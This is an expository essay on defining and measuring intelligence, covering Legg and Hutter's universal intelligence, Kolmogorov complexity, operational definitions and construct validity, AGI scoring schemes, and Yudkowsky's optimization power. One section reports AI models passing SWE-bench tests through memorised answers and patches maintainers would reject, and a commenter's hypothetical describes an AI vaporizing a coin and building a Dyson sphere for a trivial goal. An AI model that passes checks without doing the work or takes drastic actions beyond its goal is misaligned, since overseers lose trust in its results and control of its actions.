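# Defining intelligence by goals achieved: circularity, measures over world-states, and human judgement

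## What a definition of intelligence has to specify

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but many proposals in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) hold that an agent is intelligent to the degree that it achieves its goals in many different situations. The best-known version comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Such a definition appeals to people who want to compare humans, animals and machines on one scale, because it doesn't mention brains, language or consciousness. Turning it into a number requires further choices about which outcomes were possible, how likely each was, what the agent wanted and what resources it had. AI researchers have long argued over whether anyone can make those choices without already knowing which agents count as intelligent.

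The sentence condenses a survey. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions, about half of them from psychologists and the rest from dictionaries, expert groups and AI researchers. In these definitions, intelligence repeatedly appears as a property of an individual that interacts with its surroundings, has to do with success at some goal, and depends on how well the individual adapts when goals and surroundings change. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out specific mental abilities, such as the reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning listed in a statement signed by 52 experts. They treat these as means and intelligence as the effect, so a creature with quite different capacities could qualify. They also complain that some definitions rely on a term that itself needs defining, such as "abstract thinking" in the psychologist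 Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking". Their own sentence is still in use, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) puts it first among five established definitions.

### Four gaps

A chess player wins a game, a thermostat set to 20 degrees holds a room at 20 degrees, and a woman who would like to be rich buys one lottery ticket and wins. Each achieves a goal, if thermostats have goals, but most people would see a sign of intelligence only in the chess player. To explain why, a definition of intelligence as achieving goals has to specify four more things.

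A definition has to specify the list of possible outcomes. A chess game has three possible outcomes if we count results, but many more if we count final positions on the board. A room has about forty possible states if we measure its temperature in whole degrees, but an astronomical number if we count arrangements of air molecules. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, faces the same choice with a different formula, which divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description. Both quantities depend on a domain and a level of description. A brain described synapse by synapse, with sentences as its outputs, is for this purpose a different system from the same brain described molecule by molecule. Choi does not consider this a defect, since intelligence is always about something. That may be right,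 but two people who choose different levels will still get different numbers for the same brain.

A definition also has to specify how much weight each environment gets. The lottery winner brought about something very improbable, but she will almost certainly lose next week. The phrase "a wide range of environments" is meant to rule out such cases, because luck averages out over many situations. But an average needs weights, so somebody has to decide how much ordinary chess counts against lotteries, heating, or chess with altered rules. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers intervened. Deep Blue therefore ranks first if all the weight is on standard chess, but close to the bottom if the weight is spread widely.

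Legg and Hutter give another example to separate intelligence from luck. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but on that note the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who had not noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. They hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, because intelligence lies in choosing what one could expect to work.

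A third gap is how to determine what a system's goals are. The lottery winner can tell people what she wanted, but a thermostat can't, and an observer may describe it as aiming at 20 degrees or as a metal strip that bends and closes a switch. A chess player who loses to a child on purpose has also achieved a goal, though not the goal of winning. Specialists disagree about whether a thermostat has any intelligence at all. The engineer James Albus, quoted in *What is Intelligence?* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wanted a definition that would range from the thermostat to the most sophisticated computer. The AI researcher Pei Wang denies that a thermostat has any intelligence, in a mailing-list message reproduced in Tintner (2007).

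Finally, a definition has to specify the resources available. With enough money, the woman could have bought every ticket and been certain to win. The chess player could have taken ten years over each move. A commenter on the forum post *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn and gets a different score if it runs for ten years instead of ten minutes. Scoring the whole system, including its hardware and power supply, avoids this problem, but the problem returns when someone asks how good the method itself is.

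Wang includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt and work "with insufficient knowledge and resources". MIRI suggests dividing success by the resources used. Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them, and if some new kind of computer escaped them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously capable machines were intelligent. They add that no one would consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. The rat example is an argument against dividing success by brain size, but a weaker one against Wang, who holds that the purpose of intelligence is to cope with scarcity.

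A definition based on goals achieved also has to deal with wealth, since a billion dollars helps with a great many goals. In a forum exchange under *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, one participant replies that wealth is part of the state of the world and that an agent carries only its reasoning from one environment to the next. The other doubts that this gap in the definition does much harm, because people already share a sense of what "intelligence" means and will leave out wealth and muscle without being told to. That is probably true of people, but a formula has to exclude wealth and muscle explicitly.

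### Outcomes, weights and bits

A definition fixes what a word means. A measure of intelligence assigns a number to each agent, and a test is a procedure that somebody can carry out to estimate that number. Legg and Hutter use randomness to explain why they keep the three separate. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If passing the battery were the definition, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed each test, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter advise stating the concept in its strongest form and then looking for better tests. Some psychologists have instead let the tests define intelligence.

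"Measure" also has a technical meaning in mathematics, and the formal proposals depend on it. Another of Legg and Hutter's examples helps introduce it. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar for a right guess. The player is the *agent*, which chooses actions. The coins and the payout rule are the *environment*, which receives the actions and sends back observations and rewards. A *world-state*, or outcome, is one complete way the modelled part of the world could turn out. If the model keeps only the number of heads, the three world-states are 0, 1 and 2 heads.

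A *measure* is a rule that gives each set of world-states a size or a probability. For the number of heads in two coin tosses, one measure counts the three outcomes equally and gives each a probability of a third. Another assumes fair coins and gives no heads a quarter, one head a half, and two heads a quarter. Both are legitimate measures, but getting two heads is more remarkable under the second.

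An agent's preferences can also be specified in a weaker or a stronger form. A *preference ordering* only ranks outcomes. A chess player, for example, prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss. A *utility function* assigns numbers that also express how much better one outcome is than another. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, the player is indifferent between a certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing. If a draw is worth 0.9 instead, the ranking stays the same, but the player will give up a certain draw only for a chance of winning above 90 per cent. Multiplying all the numbers by ten or adding seven to each changes none of these choices, so the scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

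Improbabilities are often unwieldy numbers, so people express them in *bits*. An event of probability p has an improbability of log2(1/p) bits. A fair coin landing heads has one bit, a one-in-1,024 chance has ten, and a one-in-a-million chance has about twenty. Each extra bit halves the probability, and the bits of independent events add. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses bits to score how small a target an agent has hit, which requires only a preference ordering and a measure.

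In the coin game, two heads scores 2 bits on the fair-coin measure and about 1.6 if we merely count outcomes. The choice of measure can matter much more, as the three earlier cases show. If forty temperatures are equally likely and only one is right, the thermostat scores a little over 5 bits. A winning ticket among 16.8 million scores 24. The chess player scores 1 bit for a win if the opponents are evenly matched and we ignore draws. If we instead compare the same win with what randomly chosen legal moves would achieve against a strong opponent, the score is almost certainly far higher than the lottery ticket's.

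Environments, like outcomes, need weights. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight and still add up to a finite total. A common solution gives more weight to simpler environments and measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny K because a very short program can print it with a loop. For an equally long string that begins 111010110000010 and continues with no pattern, the shortest program is generally about as long as the string itself, since it has to contain the digits more or less as they stand.

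Most strings are also irregular. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n-10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

No program can compute K for every string. Finding a short program for a string proves that K is at most that program's length, but ruling out a shorter one requires knowing what all the shorter programs eventually print. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. K also depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer U that runs the programs. K(x) is the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x, so changing U may change every value. One universal computer can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so the change never raises K by more than that length. That difference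 hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but if an object's K is only a few dozen bits, the translation program may be longer than the object's shortest program.

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence as its weighted average success across all computable environments. Each additional bit of an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K, halves that environment's weight.

### Three complaints under one word

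Critics often call such definitions circular, meaning that only someone who already has the concept of intelligence could apply or check them. The complaint may be about the definition's terms, its settings, or the way people check it.

A definition is circular in its terms if it uses the notion it is supposed to define. Only this is circularity in the strict sense. Some definitions look circular but aren't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains. Arithmetic defines powers by two rules: m^0 is 1, and m^(n+1) is m^n times m. The second rule has a power on both sides, but applying the rules repeatedly leaves only multiplication, so the circularity is only apparent. Circularity is a problem when repeated expansion never eliminates the defined term.

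Richard Loosemore made this complaint about goal-based definitions in the mailing-list dispute that Tintner reproduces, arguing that they were circular because they contained a term "that had to be interpreted by an intelligence". Wang replied that recognising a goal does take intelligence, but that the same is true of every human concept, so all definitions would be circular by Loosemore's reasoning. He added that "goal" is at least a simpler and clearer notion than "intelligence". Wang is right about the general point, since reading a thermometer also takes some intelligence and nobody concludes that temperature is circular. But his reply leaves open whether anyone can define "goal" without referring to a mind. Legg and Hutter try to do so by replacing the goal with a reward, a number that the environment sends to the agent. This keeps the word "intelligence" out of the formula, but somebody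 still decides what earns the reward.

Decisions like that one lead to the complaint about settings, which is that a definition may have a free parameter that only someone who already knows the right answer could set. Suppose someone calculates the bits for the three cases, finds the lottery winner ahead, and adjusts the weights until the chess player leads. The finished formula doesn't mention intelligence, and a stranger could apply it mechanically, but the ranking came from the person who adjusted the weights.

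Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid free parameters in their definition of intelligence. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0 per round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent did better depends on how much the future counts. The usual solution is to choose a discount rate, but Legg and Hutter rejected it because they wanted a single definition, not a family of them. They instead required the total reward in every environment to be at most 1. Preferences about timing are then part of the environments, and the weights given to the environments determine how much each preference counts.

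Some choices of setting can be justified without any prior opinion about who is intelligent. MIRI concedes that its own working definition needs a standard set of preferences and environments, and suggests weighting these towards what people care about, with science counting more than abstract art and the solar system more than the inside of a black hole. However, the result then depends on what people find useful.

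The complaint about checking is that agreement with intuition proves little when it is the only support for a definition meant to replace those intuitions. Legg and Hutter rely on intuition fairly often. They show that their measure ranks a few simple learning programs in the expected order, and they defend the preference for simple explanations partly by noting that intelligence tests reward it. For example, the approved answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Loosemore, contrary to the complaint, insisted that a scientific definition must never make a mockery of the ordinary meaning.

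For such cases, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one and asking how satisfactory the replacement is, since it cannot be simply true or false. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies Carnap's four criteria to rival definitions of intelligence: similarity to the old concept, exactness, simplicity and fruitfulness, by which Carnap meant usefulness in stating general laws. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once included whales and seals. Zoologists gave up that much of the everyday meaning for a narrower concept that was more useful in their science. A definition of intelligence could answer the complaint about checking in the same way, if it led to new laws or predictions.

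## Operational definitions: intelligence as what the tests measure

A psychologist can avoid arguments about goals, outcomes and weights by defining intelligence as whatever an intelligence test measures. This is an *operational definition*, which specifies a concept by the procedure used to measure it.

The American physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its general form. His laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before. Every known gauge broke down along the way, so he had to devise new ones and decide what their readings meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) starts from his book *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length, which people measure with a ruler for the distance to a goalpost, by timing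 light for the distance to the moon, and through a long chain of inference for the distance to a remote star. Bridgman concluded that these are, strictly speaking, several concepts and ought to have several names. He let scientists keep one name where two methods overlap and agree, but only for convenience.

Four years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had applied much the same idea to intelligence in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He admitted that this definition was narrow, but saw no other starting point for a rigorous discussion. He regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word, and added that the definition holds "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

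Boring wanted to stop people from reading too much into intelligence test scores. Army psychologists had put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, which alarmed the public. Boring replied that Americans were likewise a nation of twenty-year-olds in height, since people stop growing taller at about that age. The capacity the tests measure stops growing in adolescence, but skill and knowledge presumably keep accumulating, and the army had competent surgeons with low scores.

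### Tests that cannot be wrong

Boring's definition is exact, and its terms aren't circular, because anyone with the questions and the answer key can work out a score without any idea of what intelligence is. But whoever wrote the questions needed such an idea, so the complaint about settings still applies, with the choice of questions as the setting.

Taken literally, the definition also implies that the test can't be wrong. Suppose a misprinted answer key gives credit for wrong answers to one question in five. Most psychologists would call the scores wrong, but a strict operationalist can't, because a procedure that defines a concept is automatically valid, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out. The misprinted test measures a second concept, and each revised edition measures yet another, so nobody can call it an improvement on the last. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whose objections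 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, complained that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, though one of its aims is a simple, unified account of the world.

Chen gives the extreme example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. The definition is very simple, and a stopwatch can settle any dispute. Its only fault is that running fast is not what people mean by intelligence, but a strict operationalist cannot object to it on those grounds.

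Bridgman later conceded that his sentence about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Boring had never been so strict. He held that learning a maze tests an animal's intelligence only if somebody shows that this ability correlates with intelligence as the existing tests measure it. Under Bridgman's rule, the maze would define a separate concept regardless of the correlation.

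### The common factor

Psychologists used correlations to extend the definition. The army's intelligence test was a battery of shorter tests, each of which seemed to measure a special ability such as arithmetic or a grasp of verbal relations. According to Boring, such short tests correlate with one another, though usually less strongly than whole batteries do. The usual explanation was that each short test measures a common factor plus a special ability of its own. In the total score, the special abilities roughly cancel out, leaving the common factor.

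In the simplest version of this model, a person's standardised score on test i is a_i × g + s_i, where g is the common factor, s_i is the special ability, and the loading a_i measures how strongly the test depends on g. If the special abilities are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between tests i and j is a_i × a_j. Suppose that vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and that arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. The loading of vocabulary is then the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42, which is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that g accounts for, so g accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in vocabulary scores and 36 per cent of the variation in puzzle scores.

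With only three tests, the model is hard to refute, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations. With four tests, four loadings must reproduce six correlations, so the model makes predictions that may fail. For example, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times that between tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times that between tests 2 and 4.

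Charles Spearman, who introduced g, thought it was a general mental ability. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores would correlate in a similar way if each test drew on a sample of many small, independent abilities and the samples overlapped. Finding a common factor in test scores therefore doesn't establish what causes it.

### Construct validity

Psychologists still needed a way to judge how well a test measured something beyond itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) supplied one in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They use the term *construct* for an attribute that a test is supposed to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that link it to other constructs and to observations. The claim that a test measures the construct therefore implies predictions, and if these keep failing, the claim must be abandoned.

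In their worked example, an investigator studying intelligence assembles seven tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, similarities, reaction time, dividing a line in half, and telling two nearby touches on the skin apart. The first four correlate and yield a large common factor, while the other three are almost unrelated to it. The investigator decides that intelligence is skill with words. Further evidence fits this interpretation, since people with low scores also misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments. Then a block-arranging test with mimed instructions turns out to depend heavily on the same factor. This casts doubt on the verbal interpretation, and the investigator has to revise the concept again.

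Psychologists can come to trust a test over the judgements that first supported it. Early psychologists valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for another explanation for the complaints, such as poor study habits. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with the thermometer, which people first accepted because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than that sense, and physicists eventually explained why it worked.

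This is a good answer to the charge that no test can be wrong, and it gives Boring's qualification a definite procedure. It also weakens the complaint about checking, because agreement with intuition is only the first of many checks. But the method requires people to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. People who disagree about what intelligence does will have the same difficulty with intelligence tests.

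### Sequences and software built to pass

All this evidence came from people, and intelligence tests rest on assumptions about who is taking them. Legg and Hutter point out that a human examinee is not a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of question. A computer might be, and it could then earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

A simple example illustrates their comparison with random sequences, in which a regular sequence passes every test in a fixed battery. Suppose the battery checks only whether 0 and 1 occur equally often, and whether the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 do. The sequence 00110011..., which repeats 0011 forever, passes both tests. It would fail a test that counts triples, because 000 never occurs. But repeating 00010111 passes that test as well, since each of the eight triples occurs once per cycle. A cycle that contains every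 block exactly once exists for blocks of any length.

The battery of randomness tests may still be useful for checking dice or coins, because nobody manufactures coins to pass it. It fails when someone designs a sequence to pass the tests. Mathematicians avoid this problem by requiring a random sequence to pass every computable test, which works as a definition but is impossible to carry out. Legg and Hutter make the same choice for intelligence when they average over all computable environments.

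AI developers ran into the practical problem with SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the issue, and must change the code so that it passes a set of automatic tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the problems, with three people checking each one. Few benchmarks were prepared so carefully, and after its release in August 2024 it became a standard measure of progress.

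In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests as one reason. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function named get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for additional features that nobody had asked for.

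The second reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The projects are public, and many AI developers train their models on public code. Given a fragment of one problem description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact human solution. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also recalled solutions to particular problems. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected a model's exposure to the benchmark in training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

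Passing the tests was also easier than satisfying the maintainers who run the projects. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each change. The maintainers would have accepted only about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. That figure allows for their own inconsistency, since they approved just 68 per cent of the human solutions that the projects had adopted. Reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to code that didn't fix the problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't do better.

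Under a strict operational definition, a model's skill at SWE-bench Verified is whatever score it gets, even if some problems are flawed and some answers memorised, so neither investigation found anything wrong. OpenAI and METR could find errors only because they took programming ability to be more than the score and compared the scores with experienced engineers' judgements. Cronbach and Meehl had cited a rule for the same problem in human testing. A test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the score, as training a model on a benchmark's answers does.

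### Human abilities as a yardstick for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless builds on human testing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this across ten domains adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of correlations between tests. Each domain has its own set of tasks and counts for a tenth of the total, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI. Two OpenAI models scored as follows, in percentage points out of ten per domain.

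| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A great deal of data supports the list of domains, but not the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally "to prioritize breadth", so speed counts as much as reasoning. The weights make little difference here. Leaving out speed and averaging the other nine domains would raise GPT-5's score only from 57 to 60.

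The method of averaging matters far more. In an ordinary average, full marks in mathematics make up for being unable to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead uses a family of averages that raise each score to the power p, take the mean, and then take the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak domains lower the result further. From nearly the same domain scores, GPT-5 gets 58 per cent at p = 1, 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 (the geometric mean), and 0 at p = -1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati recommends averaging the results over all values of p from -1 to 1, which gives 24 per cent.

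Even the figure of 16 depends on how a zero score is handled. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a millionth. Using one per cent of full marks instead would have given about 39. He supports the figure of 24 by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but percentages on different tests have no common unit.

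Fourati justifies penalising unevenness partly by the positive correlations among human abilities. But uneven scores can still be correlated. Scores in two domains correlate positively when the systems that do better than others in one also tend to do better in the other. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains. If later models kept improving everywhere, machines' scores would correlate strongly, even if every model remained far better at mathematics than at remembering.

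Human scores on one ability help predict others, but those predictions don't carry over to machines. An adult with full marks in mathematics can almost certainly retell a story heard yesterday, while GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) reports that models that score higher on the ARC puzzles do not always do better on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. Some reversals of this kind also occur between human tests, so they don't rule out a common factor in machines. But such a factor might have a different cause from the human one, such as larger training runs or practice on similar benchmarks. Cronbach and Meehl's method would work for machines, but researchers would have to establish a new network of predictions.

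Human tests also leave open whether a system qualifies by performing well when prompted or must also act on its own initiative, a question that hardly arises with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for its tradition of test construction and its precise comparison group, the well-educated adult, but finds that the definition does not answer this question.

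### One concept or several

If human intelligence tests are too closely tied to humans, another definition might suit both people and machines. Chen uses Carnap's criteria to compare six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. One criterion, exactness, here requires a term to refer to the same thing in people and in machines. "Memory" fails, for example, because it makes sense to add more memory to a computer but not to a person. Another criterion, fruitfulness, is harder to grade, and Chen concedes that only later science can settle it.

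Prediction ranks highest, because it has explanatory power and researchers can test it, but it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This is a sensible addition, since a perfect forecaster who never acted on a forecast would achieve nothing. But someone now has to decide what counts as a benefit, which brings back the problem of identifying an agent's goals.

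Chen also wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing when we compare two people as when we compare two AI systems. Bridgman would have asked for evidence that both kinds of comparison measure the same thing. Carnap's own work on "probability" gives some reason to doubt that they do. He found that people used the word for two separate notions, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and he thought that no broader concept covered both.

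Dhar and colleagues propose dropping intelligence from the evaluation of AI and measuring *generality* instead. They define a model's generality as its expected performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a task drawn from a probability distribution over tasks. They separate this from two assumptions that often accompany it, namely that a fixed set of tasks will remain representative and that a hidden property called intelligence explains success. To illustrate, they describe three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three games, and it does well. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind the games and finds that nothing of the kind can reconcile their conflicting demands.

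The illustration shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability. It doesn't show that there is no such ability, because it assumes the conflict between the games. Dropping the hidden ability also removes a reason to expect success on tasks unlike those already tried, which Cronbach and Meehl wanted a construct to provide. Dhar and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee instead. If the test tasks come from Q, measuring performance on n of them tightens the bound on the error by a factor of roughly the square root of n. The guarantee covers new tasks from the same distribution but doesn't apply if the distribution changes.

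They add a second measure, because two models can have the same average while one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They plot success against difficulty, calculate how widely it is spread, and take the reciprocal as a direct measure of generality. Their formula gives a squared spread of H³/12 for a model that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond. A model that reaches difficulty 4 therefore has eight times the spread, and an eighth of the generality, of one that reaches only difficulty 1. The measure may capture how predictable a model's failures are, but it can't rank models by how much they can do.

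The average does not have this defect, but it depends entirely on Q, just as Deep Blue's rank depended on the weight given to standard chess. Two laboratories using different tasks could rank the same systems in opposite orders, and each would be right about generality as its own tasks define it.

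## Optimization power: how small a target was hit

Averaging an agent's performance over many tasks requires a score for each task. In *Optimization*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a score that applies to anything with preferences. The less likely it was that things would have turned out at least this well without the agent, the greater the agent's *optimization power*, which he described as the ability to shape the world. He distinguished this from intelligence, which for him also depends on how efficiently an agent uses time, computing power and other resources.

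To calculate optimization power, list the possible outcomes and give each its default probability, meaning the probability it would have if the agent were absent. Rank the outcomes by the agent's preferences. Then take the outcome that actually occurred, together with every outcome that ranks as high or higher, and add up their default probabilities. Optimization power is minus log2 of that sum:

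OP(x) = −log2 P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose eight outcomes, X0 to X7, are equally likely by default, and an agent prefers higher-numbered ones. If it brings about X6, only X6 and X7 are at least as good. Their combined probability is a quarter, so the agent scores 2 bits.

| Outcome achieved | Outcomes at least as good | Default probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
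| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.4 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The formula includes the better outcomes because almost any particular outcome is improbable when there are enough possible outcomes. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 2^(-226), but if the shuffler doesn't care about the order, every order is equally good and the score is 0. *Optimization* contrasts this kind of improbability with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a vehicle that drivers like at least as much. Its designers therefore hit a very small target, even though better cars are possible.

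### Adding bits

Bits can be added across independent tasks. If an agent's outcome is in the best quarter on one task (2 bits) and the best eighth on another (3 bits), the default probability of doing at least as well on both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or 5 bits.

Adding the bits from separate tasks works only if we judge the tasks separately. Suppose an agent faces the eight-outcome task twice, gets X6 both times, and cares only about the total, which is 12. Of the 64 possible pairs, four are at least as good on both tasks, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 bits. But six pairs have a total of 12 or more, since a 5 and a 7 are as good as two 6s. The score for the total is therefore only 3.4 bits.

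A machine can also accumulate bits by repeating a task. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought it odd that a puzzle-solving machine should score 3 bits for solving a puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, though it was no better the second time. The commenter suggested measuring the work done by the total score and the machine's power by the average score per attempt.

In the same post, Yudkowsky compares optimization power with entropy. If a system is equally likely to be in any of N states, its entropy in bits is log2 N. The system with the eight outcomes therefore starts with 3 bits of entropy. An agent that forces it into one of the best two reduces the entropy to 1 bit, and this 2-bit reduction is the agent's optimization power.

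Total physical entropy can't fall, so an agent that lowers it in one place must raise it elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. Anyone who forces the switch to "saved" removes one bit of uncertainty and must release at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, for example as waste heat. The universe is no more orderly than before, but people care about the switch and not about the heat. If they cared equally about every detail of the universe, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible.

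The comparison with entropy fails when the agent's success is uncertain. Suppose an agent has an even chance of bringing about X7 (3 bits) or X4 (1 bit). The entropy of an even mixture of two separate possibilities is the average of their entropies plus one bit for not knowing which is real. The same rule would give this agent 2 + 1 = 3 bits, as much as an agent that always brings about X7. The extra bit must be dropped, which leaves the average of 2 bits.

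Optimization power also measures how surprising an outcome would be to somebody who thought that no agent was involved. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter replied that the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer present. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts. The commenter is right, but the objection applies to inferences from the score, not to the score itself.

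### Luck, wealth and position

The lottery winner scored 24 bits, but averaging over what might have happened removes nearly all of that. If the default is a ticket drawn at random, her ticket had one chance in 16.8 million of scoring 24 bits and would otherwise have scored 0, because every outcome is at least as good as losing. Her average is 1.4 millionths of a bit. But someone who picks at random among the eight outcomes still averages 1.1 bits, because scores never go below zero and so bad luck can't cancel good luck.

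Wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, as a reader named Robin pointed out in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Averaging doesn't correct for this, because a foolish king gets his way more often than a brilliant peasant year after year. The king therefore has more optimization power, which is a reasonable measure of who can change the kingdom but not of who is cleverer.

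Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has more optimization power than Einstein, not through status or strength but because he can think of an action that would not occur to Einstein, which is logging in with the password. We could correct for the king's advantage by ignoring everything outside his head, but this would not remove the idiot's advantage, because the password is in his head.

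Optimization power can also be low for a very capable agent. A third commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to power an endless search for signs that the coin survived. Without the AI, the coin already had slightly more than an even chance of not landing heads, so the AI scores slightly less than 1 bit.

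The low score comes from the AI's modest goal. No agent can score more than minus log2 of the default probability of its favourite outcome, so an agent that is easily satisfied gets few bits, even if it could achieve much more. Saving the world by setting the switch also scores 1 bit, because the formula doesn't include the stakes.

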